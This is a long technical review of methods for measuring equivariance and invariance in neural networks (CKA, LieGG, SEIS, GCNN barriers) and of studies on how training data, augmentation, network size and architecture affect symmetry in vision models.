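Dropping values raised the error by 62%, and blurring first prevented most of the increase. CKA hardly changed, and the blurred version scored lowest. Aliasing changes every feature a little but leaves the similarities between images almost intact. The shuffled scores were only about 0.04 to 0.07, so CKA was working normally but is insensitive to this kind of damage. Gruver and colleagues traced much of the translation error in convolutional networks to aliasing, so CKA is a poor choice for studying that error.

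A few unusual images can also dominate the score. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes an experiment with two identical sets of responses. Moving the response to a single example in one set reduced CKA almost to zero, although the classes were as easy to separate as before. A low score is therefore worth recomputing without the most extreme outputs, to see whether it stays low.

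### Six tasks, with and without rotated training data

To check CKA on networks with a known symmetry, Schlesinger and colleagues rotated images in half-degree steps and passed them through networks with built-in equivariance. The error vanished at the angles each network was designed for, apart from a small amount caused by resampling. On point clouds, 1 − CKA was 0.009 for a network trained on rotated data, 0.042 for one trained without rotations and 0.46 for an untrained one, which ranked first by the Lie derivative.

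They then compared ordinary networks trained with and without randomly rotated examples on six tasks:

- classifying small photographs and images of digits in various fonts
- adding colour to greyscale photographs
- predicting the flow of a fluid, on a grid and as a cloud of particles
- predicting the stress in a material, on a grid and as a cloud of particles.

For the grid tasks, Schlesinger and colleagues used a convolutional network, a U-Net (a convolutional network that outputs an image), a vision transformer and a perceptron. For the particle tasks, they used two fully connected networks and two architectures designed for unordered sets of points. They trained each combination ten times and measured CKA at the last layer, using quarter-turns for grids and 16 evenly spaced rotations for particles.

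Training on rotated examples raised CKA on most tasks but not on colorization. Schlesinger and colleagues suggest that colorization depends more on texture than on position. A network that recognises grass by its fine texture might colour it green at any angle without having seen rotated photographs. They don't test this explanation, which would require measuring how much each network relies on texture.

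A higher score isn't necessarily better in the physical tasks. The simulated fluid starts with warm regions near the bottom and cold ones near the top, and the simulated material behaves differently along one axis. Both have a preferred direction, so a network that ignored it could lose necessary information.

### Recovering the symmetry from gradients

CKA tests a transformation the experimenter chooses, whereas LieGG searches for the transformation. LieGG uses the same derivative as LEE but treats the generator as unknown. Otto and colleagues place both in one framework, in which finding a model's symmetries is a linear algebra problem.

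For a network F with a single output, a generator A leaves the output unchanged if

Σᵢⱼ (∂F/∂xᵢ) Aᵢⱼ xⱼ = 0

for every example x. The network supplies the gradients and the data supply x, so each example gives one linear equation for the entries of A. Stacking these equations produces the network polarization matrix, E. A singular value decomposition of E then finds the matrices A that bring the left-hand side closest to zero, together with a singular value σ for each that measures how close it gets.

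For F(x, y) = x² + y², the gradient is (2x, 2y), and each example contributes the row (2x², 2xy, 2xy, 2y²). The entries (0, −1, 1, 0) solve the equation at every point. As a matrix, they map (x, y) to (−y, x), which is the velocity of a rotation. LieGG therefore recovers the rotation symmetry without anyone specifying it in advance.

Moskalev and colleagues define two scores. Symmetry variance is σ²/N, where σ is the smallest singular value and N is the number of examples. It measures how far the network is from being invariant to the symmetry it has learned best. If the true symmetry is known, symmetry bias is the distance between a recovered generator and the nearest true one. Adding 0.1x to F in the example leaves an error of −0.1y. If the average of y² is 1 and the data are spread evenly around the centre, the symmetry variance is about 0.005. This is half the LEE of the same function,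 because LieGG scales the generator to length 1.

For images, A has to be restricted. A 28 × 28 image of a digit has 784 pixel values, so an unrestricted A would have 614,656 unknown entries. With fewer images than unknowns, the equations always have exact solutions, whatever the network has learned. Moskalev and colleagues therefore restrict A to a 2 × 2 matrix that moves pixel positions. This matrix can represent rotation, scaling, stretching and shearing, but not translation. They also blur the images slightly so that brightness changes smoothly between pixels, because the method needs the slope of the image at every position.

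The first validation of LieGG used a function of two five-dimensional vectors that depends only on their lengths and the angle between them, so rotating both together doesn't change its value. LieGG recovered the generators of these rotations from a fully connected network trained on the function, even when the training set was small. More data made the network more invariant. For an untrained network with the symmetry built in, LieGG correctly measured zero variance and zero bias.

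The second validation used rotated handwritten digits. Moskalev and colleagues recovered rotation from both a two-layer and a six-layer network, but the generator from the smaller one also contained some scaling and shearing. Neither network was fully invariant. Across a larger set of networks, symmetry variance correlated with accuracy at −0.49, so more invariant networks tended to be more accurate. Some networks with different symmetry scores were equally accurate, however.

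LieGG's main limitation for hidden layers is that it assumes the output is invariant. If a layer returns a two-dimensional input vector v unchanged, rotating the input rotates the output. LieGG would require Av = 0 for every v, which only A = 0 satisfies, so it would find no symmetry. This explains the LieGG score of 0.437 that Schlesinger and colleagues obtained for 128 features that rotated with the input, compared with 0.00003 for an invariant output and 0.0002 for a layer of 64 invariant features. CKA gave the rotating features an error of zero.

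One could also treat the generator B of the output's action as unknown, because JAx − Bf(x) = 0 is still linear in A and B. But with 128 features, B adds 16,384 unknowns, and any linear dependence among the features would create false solutions. LieGG is also limited to connected groups, so it can't detect mirroring or a symmetry that holds only for quarter-turns.

### Separate scores for equivariance and invariance

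CKA can be high whether a layer's features moved or stayed the same. SEIS, which Lin and colleagues introduced in February 2026, gives a separate score for each case. It treats each position in a feature map as a feature to compare, and each channel of each image as one observation. For a batch of b images with c channels on an h × w grid, this gives a matrix A with hw rows and bc columns, and a second matrix A′ for the transformed images.

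The method then proceeds in two steps. A singular value decomposition first reduces each matrix to the directions that contain 99% of its variance. Canonical correlation analysis next searches for a weighted sum of positions in A and another in A′ whose values have the highest possible correlation. It repeats this for further pairs that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. If the pair i has weights wᵢ and vᵢ and correlation ρᵢ, the scores for r pairs are

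S_equiv = (1/r) Σ ρᵢ

S_inv = (1/r) Σ ρᵢ |cos(wᵢ, vᵢ)|.

If mirroring moves the values at the left edge to the right edge, the left edge of A matches the right edge of A′ perfectly. S_equiv is high, but S_inv is low because the weights are on different positions. The weights have to be converted back to grid positions before the comparison, because in the reduced coordinates a pure rearrangement of positions could leave the weights unchanged and make S_inv falsely high.

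Lin and colleagues tested the scores on one convolutional layer's activations for handwritten digits. Both scores were close to 1 when they compared the activations with themselves and close to 0 when they compared them with random data. Shifting, scaling or rotating the activations lowered S_inv sharply but kept S_equiv above 0.85. These tests transformed the feature maps directly instead of the input images, so every map stayed in its own channel and the tests couldn't show what happens when channels swap places.

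In trained networks, the scores changed with depth. In an ImageNet-trained ResNet-101 tested with small random rotations, shifts and changes of scale, S_equiv fell from 0.94 in the early layers to 0.51 at the end. In a vision transformer, S_equiv started at 0.44, rose to about 0.59 and ended at 0.47, while S_inv never exceeded 0.06. These trends were similar whether Lin and colleagues kept 95% of the variance, 99.5%, or an amount in between.

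Schlesinger and colleagues tested the missing case with a network in which rotation moves features both across the grid and between channels. SEIS detected equivariance when they rotated only the grid. When they applied the network's true action, which also mixes the channels, the SEIS result indicated that the information had been destroyed. The same problem arises with the two mirrored filters, because SEIS compares a's map for the original image with a's map for the mirrored one, but the matching responses are now in b's channel.

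This is a serious weakness when looking for rotated copies of features, because a layer made of such copies achieves equivariance by moving responses between channels. It matters less for the results on trained networks, since Lin and colleagues rotated images by at most 15°. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 are roughly 36° apart in orientation, so a rotation that small would leave much of the response in the same channel.

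Because SEIS treats channels as observations, it would give two perfect scores to a layer whose output differed between channels but never changed from image to image. A and A′ would be identical for such a layer. Comparing each image with a transformed copy of a different image would expose this problem. Schlesinger and colleagues included such a control for their network and obtained an S_equiv of 0.14 and an S_inv of 0.08. SEIS also needs the full grid of positions, so it can't score point clouds or features that a network has averaged over the whole image.

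## Checking whether a network's weights are close to an equivariant design

Equivariance error describes what a network computes, whether we measure it at the output or in a hidden layer. A group convolutional network has a stronger property, because its weights come in tied copies. For some activation functions, mathematicians can now say whether an unconstrained network that behaves symmetrically must also have symmetric weights. For ReLU, the best evidence comes from experiments that average a network with its own mirror image.

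### Which hidden actions an activation function allows

To find out which hidden actions are possible, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, ask which invertible matrices A can be moved past an activation function σ, so that

σ(Az) = Bσ(z)

for some invertible matrix B and every vector z. If A describes how a transformation acts just before the activation function, B describes how it acts just after.

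The proof by Bökman and Kahl that ReLU allows only permutations with positive scaling has three steps:

1. Let z be −1 in position k and 0 elsewhere. ReLU turns z into zeros, so the right side is zero. The left side is then zero only if column k of A has no negative entries.
2. Let z be +1 in position k and 0 elsewhere. The left side is now column k of A and the right side is column k of B, so A = B.
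3. Suppose a row of A has two positive entries, p and q. Let z be −q where the row has p, and p where it has q. The left side is ReLU(−pq + pq) = 0. On the right, ReLU removes the −q before the multiplication, which leaves pq. This is a contradiction, so each row has only one positive entry.

Other activation functions allow different actions.

| Activation function | Allowed hidden actions |
|---|---|
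| none | any invertible linear map |
| sigmoid, GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU) | permutations |
| ReLU | permutations with positive scaling |
| tanh | permutations with sign flips |
| powers, such as z³ | permutations with any non-zero scaling |

Godfrey and colleagues checked that the restriction matters in practice. They applied a random matrix to the channels of one layer in a trained five-layer convolutional network, just before the layer's ReLU. They then froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest. The network recovered much more of its accuracy when the matrix was allowed than when it was a random rotation of the feature space.

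### Symmetric behaviour without symmetric layers

A neuron that never affects the output can break its layer's equivariance, as in the earlier example with a constant output. Shahverdi and colleagues show how to repair this in a network with two hidden neurons, σ(x₁ + x₂) and σ(2x₁ + 3x₂). The network's output is −2 times the first plus 0 times the second. Swapping x₁ and x₂ leaves the output unchanged but turns the second neuron's value into σ(3x₁ + 2x₂), which no neuron in the layer computes. Setting the second neuron's incoming weights to zero as well makes both layers equivariant without changing the function the network computes.

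Other networks can't be given symmetric layers without increasing their error. Bökman and Kahl consider a network with a single hidden ReLU neuron approximating |x|, which doesn't change when x changes sign. Because there is no second neuron to swap it with, the only version with symmetric layers outputs 0 everywhere. The asymmetric network ReLU(x) is correct for every positive x, so its average error is half that of the zero network if positive and negative inputs are equally common. Two hidden neurons can represent |x| exactly with symmetric layers, since ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|.

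A more realistic case involves features that always occur together with their mirror images. Suppose that every picture in one class contains both a "<" and a ">", and that a network's only filter detects "<". The mirror image of such a picture also contains a "<", so the network's output is invariant on these data. It isn't invariant in general, because a picture with only a ">" would give a different output from its mirror image. Bökman and Kahl suggest that textures may work this way. An elephant's skin has wrinkles in many orientations, so a small network may do better by detecting several textures, each in one orientation, than by detecting one texture in every orientation.

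An output test on photographs would give such a network a low error even though its filters have no mirrored copies. Test images that show the feature in only one orientation would reveal the difference.

### The theorem for identifiable networks

The theorem of Shahverdi and colleagues shows that if a network is exactly equivariant and its weights are identifiable, every layer is equivariant under some action. Weights are identifiable if any other weights that compute the same function differ from them only by the actions that the activation function allows. The theorem also covers some networks with inactive or duplicate neurons, but an inactive neuron's incoming and outgoing weights must all be zero, so it applies to the example with σ(2x₁ + 3x₂) only after the repair.

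The main idea is visible in a two-layer network f(x) = W₂σ(W₁x) that is invariant to mirroring. Let M be the matrix that mirrors the input. If we replace W₁ with W₁M, the network computes f(Mx), which equals f(x). Two sets of weights now compute the same function, so identifiability requires an allowed matrix P with

W₁M = PW₁ and W₂ = W₂P⁻¹.

The first equation means that mirroring the input has the same effect as applying P to the hidden neurons, and the second means that applying P doesn't change the output layer's result. Mirroring twice changes nothing, and identifiability allows only one matrix for each transformation, so P² must be the identity, which makes P a proper hidden action. In a deeper network, the same argument gives one such matrix for every hidden layer.

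Identifiability has been proved for fully connected tanh networks, so after removing inactive and duplicate neurons, an experimenter needs to look only for permutations with sign flips. The theorem doesn't determine which of these actions training will produce.

### What the theorem leaves open

In a ReLU network, two neurons with opposite weights can cancel the effect of the activation function, because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. A layer can then pass a value on unchanged, which creates additional ways to compute the same function. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves that nearly every ReLU architecture has a whole region of weight space in which the weights are identifiable. It also constructs regions where the weights are not identifiable even though no neuron can be removed. Equivariant weights make up a thin slice of weight space, and we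 don't know in general which kind of region they fall in.

Skip connections in ResNets and transformers add a block's input to its output, y = x + F(x). If mirroring reorders the channels of x, it must reorder the channels of F(x) in the same way, or the sum won't be equivariant. Godfrey and colleagues therefore require layers joined by skip connections to share an action, and found no comparable rule for layers inside a block. Shahverdi and colleagues leave skip connections out of their theorem.

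The proof requires two networks that compute exactly the same function, but trained networks are only approximately equivariant. *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* (2018) proves that two networks can compute almost the same function even when any weights that produce one function are far from any weights that produce the other. A small equivariance error therefore doesn't guarantee a small asymmetry in the weights.

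Some symmetries also hold only on the data. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, point out that a neuron with no connection to one pixel may still recover its value from correlated pixels nearby, so neurons with quite different weights can be interchangeable on real images. Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, describe a related effect in a small transformer that classifies 3D shapes given as sets of points. Attention weights depend only on differences between scores, so rotating a particular shape can leave them unchanged even if the weight matrices aren't perfectly symmetric. After the network was trained on 16 rotated copies of each shape, its attention maps hardly changed when the researchers rotated new shapes.

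**Training.** The theorem describes symmetric solutions but doesn't explain how training reaches them. Nordenfors and Flinth (2025), in *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance*, show that, under certain conditions, weights that start out exactly equivariant stay so when the training data include every transformed copy. Weights that start nearby may still drift away. A penalty of

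(γ/2) × (squared size of the non-equivariant part of the weights)

pulls them back if γ is large enough. Nordenfors and Flinth tested this on handwritten digits with small convolutional networks that started close to equivariance under quarter-turns. With γ = 1, the networks trained on rotated digits stayed close, while those trained on upright digits drifted considerably. With γ = 0.0001, the networks trained on rotated digits drifted too.

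Conservation laws are unlikely to explain mirrored filters in ordinary classifiers, even though symmetries often produce conserved quantities in physics. *Conservation Laws from Data Symmetry in Neural Networks* (Gallev, Shahverdi and Flinth, 2026) proves that, for finite groups and a family of losses that includes the logistic loss, symmetric data generally add no conserved quantities to training.

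### Averaging a network with its mirror image

With so much unproved for ReLU, Bökman and Kahl tested trained networks directly. Their GCNN barrier measures how much accuracy a network loses when we average it with a mirrored copy of itself:

1. Copy the network and flip every filter from left to right. For any image, the copy's feature maps are then the mirror images of those that the original network produces for the mirrored image, apart from edge effects caused by stride.
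2. Run both networks on training images and measure the similarity between their channels. In each layer, find the one-to-one pairing with the best overall match.
3. Reorder the copy's channels to match the original. Reorder the inputs of the next layer in the same way, so that the copy still computes the same function.
4. Average the two sets of weights.
5. Correct the mean and variance of each channel, as explained below.
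6. Measure the accuracy of the original, the copy and the merged network.

If θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of the original and the reordered copy, and ζ is the test accuracy, the barrier is

[½(ζ(θ₁) + ζ(θ₂)) − ζ(½(θ₁ + θ₂))] / [½(ζ(θ₁) + ζ(θ₂))].

For example, if both networks are 80% accurate and the merged one is 76% accurate, the barrier is 0.04/0.80 = 0.05.

For example, suppose a layer has two filters that are almost mirror images, (1, 0, −1) and (−1, 0, 0.8). Flipping them gives (−1, 0, 1) and (0.8, 0, −1). If we averaged these with the originals in the same order, we would get (0, 0, 0) and (−0.1, 0, −0.1), and the layer would lose nearly all its signal. If we swap the flipped filters before averaging, we get (0.9, 0, −1) and (−1, 0, 0.9), which are exact mirror images.

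The merged weights of a whole network also satisfy the kernel constraint exactly whenever the pairing is mutual, meaning that if channel 5 matches channel 9, channel 9 also matches channel 5. The barrier is therefore the share of accuracy that a network loses when we force its weights into an equivariant design. A GCNN already has weights of this form, so its barrier should be zero.

Step 5 uses REPAIR, an existing correction for merged networks. If two channels have a variance of 1 and a correlation of r, their average has a variance of (1 + r)/2. For r = 0.5 this is 0.75, and the signal weakens further in every layer. REPAIR rescales each merged channel so that its statistics match the average of the two original channels' statistics. Without this step, a network with imperfect copies would lose accuracy simply because its signals had faded.

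The procedure can overestimate a network's asymmetry. It doesn't test permutations with scaling, although ReLU allows them. The matching also sometimes fails, even for GCNNs, whose correct pairs are known. Bökman and Kahl found that these failures occurred mainly in layers with many near-zero filters, which are hard to tell apart.

### The argument from the permutation conjecture

Bökman and Kahl also had a theoretical reason to expect low barriers. The channels in a layer have no natural order, so two networks may learn similar features in different orders. Entezari and colleagues conjectured that for most networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of updating weights after each small batch of data, the channels can be reordered so that averaging the weights of any two networks loses almost no accuracy.

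Suppose we copy a randomly initialized convolutional network and mirror every filter in the copy. The copy's starting weights are as likely to be drawn at random as the original's. We train the original on a sequence of images and the copy on the mirrored images in the same order. If mirrored images are as common as unmirrored ones in the training data, the two sequences are equally likely. Every update to the copy is then the mirror image of the corresponding update to the original, so the trained copy is the trained original with its filters mirrored.

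Both are ordinary trained networks, so by the conjecture some reordering of the channels should align them. In the notation of the kernel constraint, this means

τ(ψ) ≈ P₁ψP₀ᵀ,

and the network is close to a GCNN, provided that the pairings are mutual. Bökman and Kahl therefore conjecture that most convolutional networks trained on mirror-symmetric image data are close to GCNNs. The same reasoning applies to quarter-turns if the training data are symmetric under them.

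The last step goes further than the original conjecture, which predicts only that averaging the aligned weights reduces accuracy only slightly, not that the weights are nearly equal. Support for the conjecture is also mixed. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) note in *Do We Really Need Permutations?* that earlier experiments on CIFAR-10 needed very wide networks to make the barrier small, such as a ResNet-20 with 32 times the usual width. Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one CIFAR-10 network to the later layers of another, using only the transformations that ReLU allows. The accuracy loss was below about 10% at most layers, but an unrestricted linear map did noticeably better, so the neurons of separately trained networks are not simply reordered versions of each other.

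### VGG11 on CIFAR-10

In the 2023 experiments, Bökman and Kahl trained 24 VGG11 networks of each type and kept 18 to 24 of each after discarding failed runs. They trained all types except one on randomly mirrored images. An invariance loss, ‖f(x) − f(τ(x))‖, directly penalises differences between the outputs for an image and its mirror image. The invariance error in the table is the same difference divided by the average length of the two outputs. The last column gives the barrier for merging two separately trained networks of the same type.

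| Network | Accuracy | Invariance error | GCNN barrier | Barrier for two separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without mirrored images | 87.9% | 0.410 | 0.050 | not reported |
| Trained with mirrored images | 90.1% | 0.282 | 0.040 | 0.051 |
| Invariance loss after 20% of training | 90.2% | 0.126 | 0.013 | not reported |
| Invariance loss throughout | 89.2% | 0.063 | 0.0019 | 0.037 |
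| GCNN | 89.9% | about 10⁻⁶ | 0.0009 | 0.066 |

The networks trained with an invariance loss throughout are strong evidence that invariant networks have symmetric layers. That loss does not refer to individual filters, yet forcing the weights into an equivariant design reduced accuracy by only 0.2%. Merging two such networks reduced it about 20 times as much, so a general tolerance for averaging weights doesn't explain the result. In the first layer of one such network, nearly every filter was either symmetric or had a mirrored twin. The unconstrained networks seemed to have both invariant and permuted channels, whereas the GCNN in this comparison had only permuted ones.

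Support for the broader conjecture is weaker. The barrier for ordinary training with mirrored images is 0.040, only about a fifth lower than the 0.051 for separate networks. A network trained this way shares more structure with its mirror image than with another network, but it is still much further from a GCNN than the networks trained with an invariance loss.

A low barrier would also be weaker evidence that a very wide network is close to an equivariant design. Ito and colleagues averaged pairs of separately trained VGG11 networks with 16 times the usual width and lost 1.3 percentage points of accuracy without matching any channels. They lost 7.0 points when they matched channels by their weights. In another test, wide networks stayed accurate after merging even when the researchers had first shuffled one network's channels at random. Anyone measuring the GCNN barrier of a wide network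 should therefore repeat the measurement with randomly paired channels.

### ResNet-50 on ImageNet

Bökman and Kahl also measured the barrier for ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. They compared networks trained on labelled images with four self-supervised networks, which learn from unlabelled images by producing similar features for differently altered copies of the same image, including mirrored copies.

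| Training method | Accuracy | Invariance error | GCNN barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, newer recipe | 80.3% | 0.284 | 0.055 |
| Labels, older recipe | 76.1% | 0.228 | 0.038 |
| Labels, older recipe with invariance loss | 75.4% | 0.070 | 0.005 |
| BYOL | 70.4% | 0.292 | 0.118 |
| DINO | 75.3% | 0.169 | 0.166 |
| MoCo v3 | 74.6% | 0.160 | 0.081 |
| SimSiam | 68.3% | 0.174 | 0.121 |

For the two networks trained on labels without an invariance loss, merging reduced accuracy by 4.4 and 2.9 percentage points. REPAIR reported a 20-point drop from merging two separate ResNet-50 networks. The gap between the two kinds of merging is much larger than for VGG11, so the ImageNet results support the conjecture better.

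The self-supervised networks (DINO, MoCo v3 and SimSiam) had lower invariance errors than the ordinary supervised networks but higher barriers. Bökman and Kahl call this curious but don't explain it. The networks may achieve invariance through mixtures of channels, which a permutation can't describe, or through features that occur in both orientations in most photographs. They may also tolerate averaging less well. Merging two separately trained DINO networks would help test the last possibility, but the only baseline comes from supervised networks.

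Part of the error comes from image size. The usual width of 224 pixels is incompatible with exact mirror symmetry in layers with a stride of 2, so Bökman and Kahl repeated some experiments at 225 pixels. With an invariance loss, the invariance error fell from 0.070 to 0.002 and the barrier from 0.005 to 0.00007. With the older supervised recipe and no invariance loss, the invariance error also fell, from 0.228 to 0.162, but the barrier rose from 0.038 to 0.056. This last comparison is between a publicly released network and one that Bökman and Kahl trained, so the rise may reflect variation between training runs.

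### Mirrored filters in tanh and GELU networks

In 2026, Shahverdi and colleagues looked for the structures that their theorem predicts. They trained small fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 images reduced to 14 × 14 pixels, some as classifiers and others as autoencoders, which are trained to reproduce their input. The first of the four layers had 64 neurons, followed by either tanh or GELU. During the second half of training, an added loss encouraged equivariance to left-right mirroring but placed no conditions on individual layers.

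Most first-layer filters in the tanh networks were symmetric, had a mirrored copy, or had a mirrored copy with reversed signs. Mirroring the input therefore permutes the neurons and flips some signs, which are the actions that commute with tanh. The GELU networks, especially the autoencoder, also contained many filters with a sign-reversed copy that was not mirrored.

Shahverdi and colleagues measured the symmetry by fitting a linear map from a layer's features for an input to its features for the mirrored input. They fitted the map on 100,000 images of random noise and tested it on another 100,000. The table gives the median relative error after the first activation function and after the linear layer that follows it. Up-down mirroring, which the training did not encourage, serves as a comparison.

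| Position and mirroring | Autoencoder, tanh | Autoencoder, GELU | Classifier, tanh | Classifier, GELU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First activation, left-right | 0.029 | 0.40 | 0.077 | 0.19 |
| First activation, up-down | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Second linear layer, left-right | 0.022 | 0.11 | 0.054 | 0.064 |
| Second linear layer, up-down | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

The first layer reduces 588 pixel values to 64 features, so it loses most of the information in a noise image. This rules out one possible explanation for a good linear fit, that the layer has simply preserved the whole image. The errors are also lower for left-right than for up-down mirroring in every case. The autoencoders' up-down errors are fairly low too, probably because reproducing an image is itself an up-down symmetric task.

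The GELU autoencoder is the exception. Its error is 0.40 after the first activation function but only 0.11 one linear layer later. Like ReLU, GELU satisfies σ(z) − σ(−z) = z. If one neuron has the weights w and another has −w, the next layer can recover w·x by subtracting their outputs, which cancels the effect of the activation function. This helps an autoencoder, which has to pass the image through nearly unchanged, and it explains the sign-reversed copies.

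It also explains the two errors. Suppose the network has recovered several linear features w·x in this way. Mirroring can change them by any linear map, so the layer needs no mirrored filters. But that map doesn't describe how mirroring changes the values before the subtraction, because GELU is nonlinear. The equivariance therefore appears only after the second linear layer.

ReLU networks can do the same, so a method that looks for permutations in every layer could miss a symmetry that is present after two linear layers. The GCNN barrier would then be high even for an equivariant network. This could partly explain why the self-supervised networks have high barriers, although nobody has tested whether they contain such pairs of filters.

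Shahverdi and colleagues also trained an autoencoder with an eight-head attention layer in place of the first linear layer. Each head computes its own attention pattern over the image. When they mirrored the input, most heads produced an approximately mirrored pattern, but two also swapped patterns with each other, much as mirrored filters swap responses. This is a single qualitative example, and identifiability remains unproved for deep networks with ordinary softmax attention.

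## What makes standard networks more or less equivariant

Researchers have used these measurements to compare networks that differ in training data, size, training method and architecture. In 2022, Gruver and colleagues made the broadest comparison, computing LEE, the average squared rate at which the output departs from equivariance, for 410 publicly available ImageNet classifiers. The classifiers included convolutional networks, vision transformers and Mixers. The transformations were small shifts, rotations and shears (which slant the image).

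More accurate models had lower equivariance errors for all three transformations. Among equally accurate models, convolutional networks had no significant advantage over transformers and Mixers, even for shifts.

A larger network or a better training method could improve both equivariance and accuracy, so the correlation doesn't show that equivariance makes a network accurate. Confidence may also contribute to the correlation, because the survey computed LEE from class probabilities. In a two-class network, the probability p changes p(1 − p) times as fast as the difference between the logits. This factor is 0.21 for p = 0.7 and about 0.01 for p = 0.99. LEE squares the rate, so the same change in the logits gives an LEE about 450 times smaller in the more confident network. An accurate, confident network could therefore have a low LEE even if its logits are no less sensitive to shifts than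 those of a less confident network.

### Training data

Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, tried to separate the effects of data, augmentation and architecture. They compared trained and untrained versions of an 18-layer ResNet and a vision transformer, using the features just before the classifier. Their score is

invariance = (b − d(f(x), f(g·x))) / b,

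where d is the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) and b is the average distance between an image and a transformed version of a different image. A score of 1 means that the transformation has no effect. A score of 0 means that it changes the features as much as replacing the image would.

Training on ImageNet made both networks more invariant to shifts and to changes in colour and brightness. Average invariance to zooming in stayed about the same, and invariance to rotation and shear fell. Adding the usual augmentation slightly increased invariance to shifts and had little or no clear effect on the rest. Bouchacourt and colleagues conclude that learned invariance comes mainly from the data.

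The fall in rotation invariance can be consistent with the 2022 survey's finding that more accurate networks had lower rotation errors, because the survey compared trained networks with one another, while this experiment compared trained networks with untrained ones. LEE also measures only the beginning of a rotation, which acts mostly as a local shift. A network can become more stable under such tiny rotations while learning that photographs are usually upright.

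Bouchacourt and colleagues tested which transformations account for the variety in ImageNet by taking pairs of images from the same class and transforming one of them. If this made the pair's features more similar, they counted the transformation as a source of variation in that class. No transformation raised similarity in every class. The best one for each class raised it by 3.4% on average, and 78% of these best transformations changed colour or brightness rather than geometry. Rotation raised similarity most for fabrics such as velvet and wool, which have no natural upright position. Transformations that networks became more invariant to during training were more likely to be among a class's top five.

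This last result supports the idea that networks learn the variation in their data, but it isn't independent evidence, because the similarity scores came from a network trained on the same images. The experiment also didn't change how much the photographs vary. A more direct test would be to train the same network on datasets with different amounts of rotation.

Kvinge and colleagues came closer to such a test with overhead images of ships and other maritime objects, which can point in any direction. They trained four architectures on these images, starting either from random weights or from weights trained on ImageNet. The networks that started from random weights had features more invariant to rotation. The ImageNet weights probably carried over some bias toward upright objects, and further training reduced it only slightly. The networks that started from ImageNet weights were still slightly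 more accurate, and the two groups' class probabilities did not differ consistently in invariance.

### Augmentation

Random resized cropping, a standard augmentation for ImageNet, cuts out a randomly placed part of the image and resizes it to a fixed size. In the 2021 experiments, it raised the ResNet's accuracy from 63.5% to 70.1%. Random shifts alone raised it to 69.1%, although a convolutional network is already largely equivariant to shifts. Accuracy improved much more than shift invariance did, so most of the benefit may come from something else, such as the greater variety of training images.

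Bruintjes and colleagues found a clearer effect in hidden layers when they trained a 44-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with one augmentation at a time and scored each version by channel matching. Random crops and RandAugment, which applies random changes such as shifts and rotations, raised translation equivariance from the middle layers onward. Horizontal flips did not significantly affect it. The equivariance and invariance scores were the same, so the responses stayed in their own channels when the image moved.

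Augmentation had a clearer effect on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, perhaps because CIFAR-10 is much smaller, although the two studies also used different scores. In the October 2026 study by Schlesinger and colleagues, training on randomly rotated examples also raised CKA scores on most of the six tasks.

Augmentation can make the output invariant without making every layer equivariant. Kvinge and colleagues trained ten ordinary convolutional networks on randomly rotated digits and measured the error for rotations in steps of 45°. During training, the error fell in the features before the classifier and in the class probabilities, but not in the earlier layers. They conclude that the final layers produce most of the invariance.

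The main test of the earlier layers assumed that each feature map rotates within its own channel. It would miss rotated copies of a feature in different channels, so the result rules out only the simplest kind of equivariant layer.

### Size of the network and dataset

Gruver and colleagues also compared closely related models from their survey. The translation error fell as the number of parameters grew in one family of transformers and one of convolutional networks. It also fell when a ResMLP, an architecture similar to a Mixer, was trained on more data.

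For comparison, they measured a ResNet-50 with Zhang's blurring layers, which reduce aliasing. The blurring lowered the error noticeably, but they write that dataset size, model size and modern training methods have "a much greater impact". In one of their examples, though, they call the effect of new training methods on a ResNeXt-50 only "on par" with that of blurring. These are case studies of a few models, not controlled experiments, so they show that scale can matter as much as an anti-aliasing layer, but not that it always matters more.

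Bruintjes and colleagues seem to find the opposite effect of size. They trained a 40-layer network on CIFAR-10 at one, two, four and eight times its basic width, and the hidden layers of the wider versions were less equivariant to translation. They suggest that a small network benefits more from equivariant features because it has to represent images more compactly.

The two results can both be true. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, invariance in the final layers was about the same at every width, so a wide network can use more position-dependent features and still discard position at the end. The survey's larger models also differed from its smaller ones in more than width, and the survey measured only the models' outputs.

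### Training recipe

The ResNeXt-50 comparison held the architecture and size fixed. One version used an improved training recipe with stronger augmentation, and another used semi-supervised training, which adds unlabelled images. Both had lower translation errors than the original.

The improved recipe relies heavily on Mixup, which averages two images and their labels, and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. Gruver and colleagues note that neither has an obvious connection to equivariance. Mixup may reduce LEE by teaching the network to change its output gradually between images. A smoother function has smaller derivatives in every direction, including the direction of a shift, so its LEE can fall without the network treating shifts differently from other changes. Dividing the error by the typical distance between outputs for different images would help test this explanation.

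CutMix alone didn't help in the CIFAR-10 experiments, and it lowered translation equivariance in the middle layers. The recipe's benefit may therefore come from its other components or appear only at the output.

The training objective matters more directly when it rewards invariance. Kvinge and colleagues compared four ResNets under mirroring, two trained on labels and two self-supervised. SimCLR was the most invariant by a wide margin. This is expected, because its contrastive loss pulls together the features of differently altered copies of an image, including mirrored ones, and pushes apart those of different images. DINO, the other self-supervised network, has no contrastive loss. It was less invariant than SimCLR, and its rank relative to the label-trained networks depended on the distance measure. Self-supervision therefore doesn't by itself guarantee more invariance than training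 on labels.

### Architecture

According to the 2022 survey, transformers are about as equivariant as convolutional networks of the same accuracy. But Bruintjes and colleagues found less equivariance to shifts and 90-degree rotations inside the transformer and Mixer they tested than inside four convolutional networks.

| | Gruver and colleagues | Bruintjes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 410 | 6 |
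| Where they measured | output | hidden layers and output |
| Shifts | infinitesimal | 1 to 32 whole pixels, diagonally |
| Assumed hidden action | none needed | each channel corresponds to one other channel or itself |
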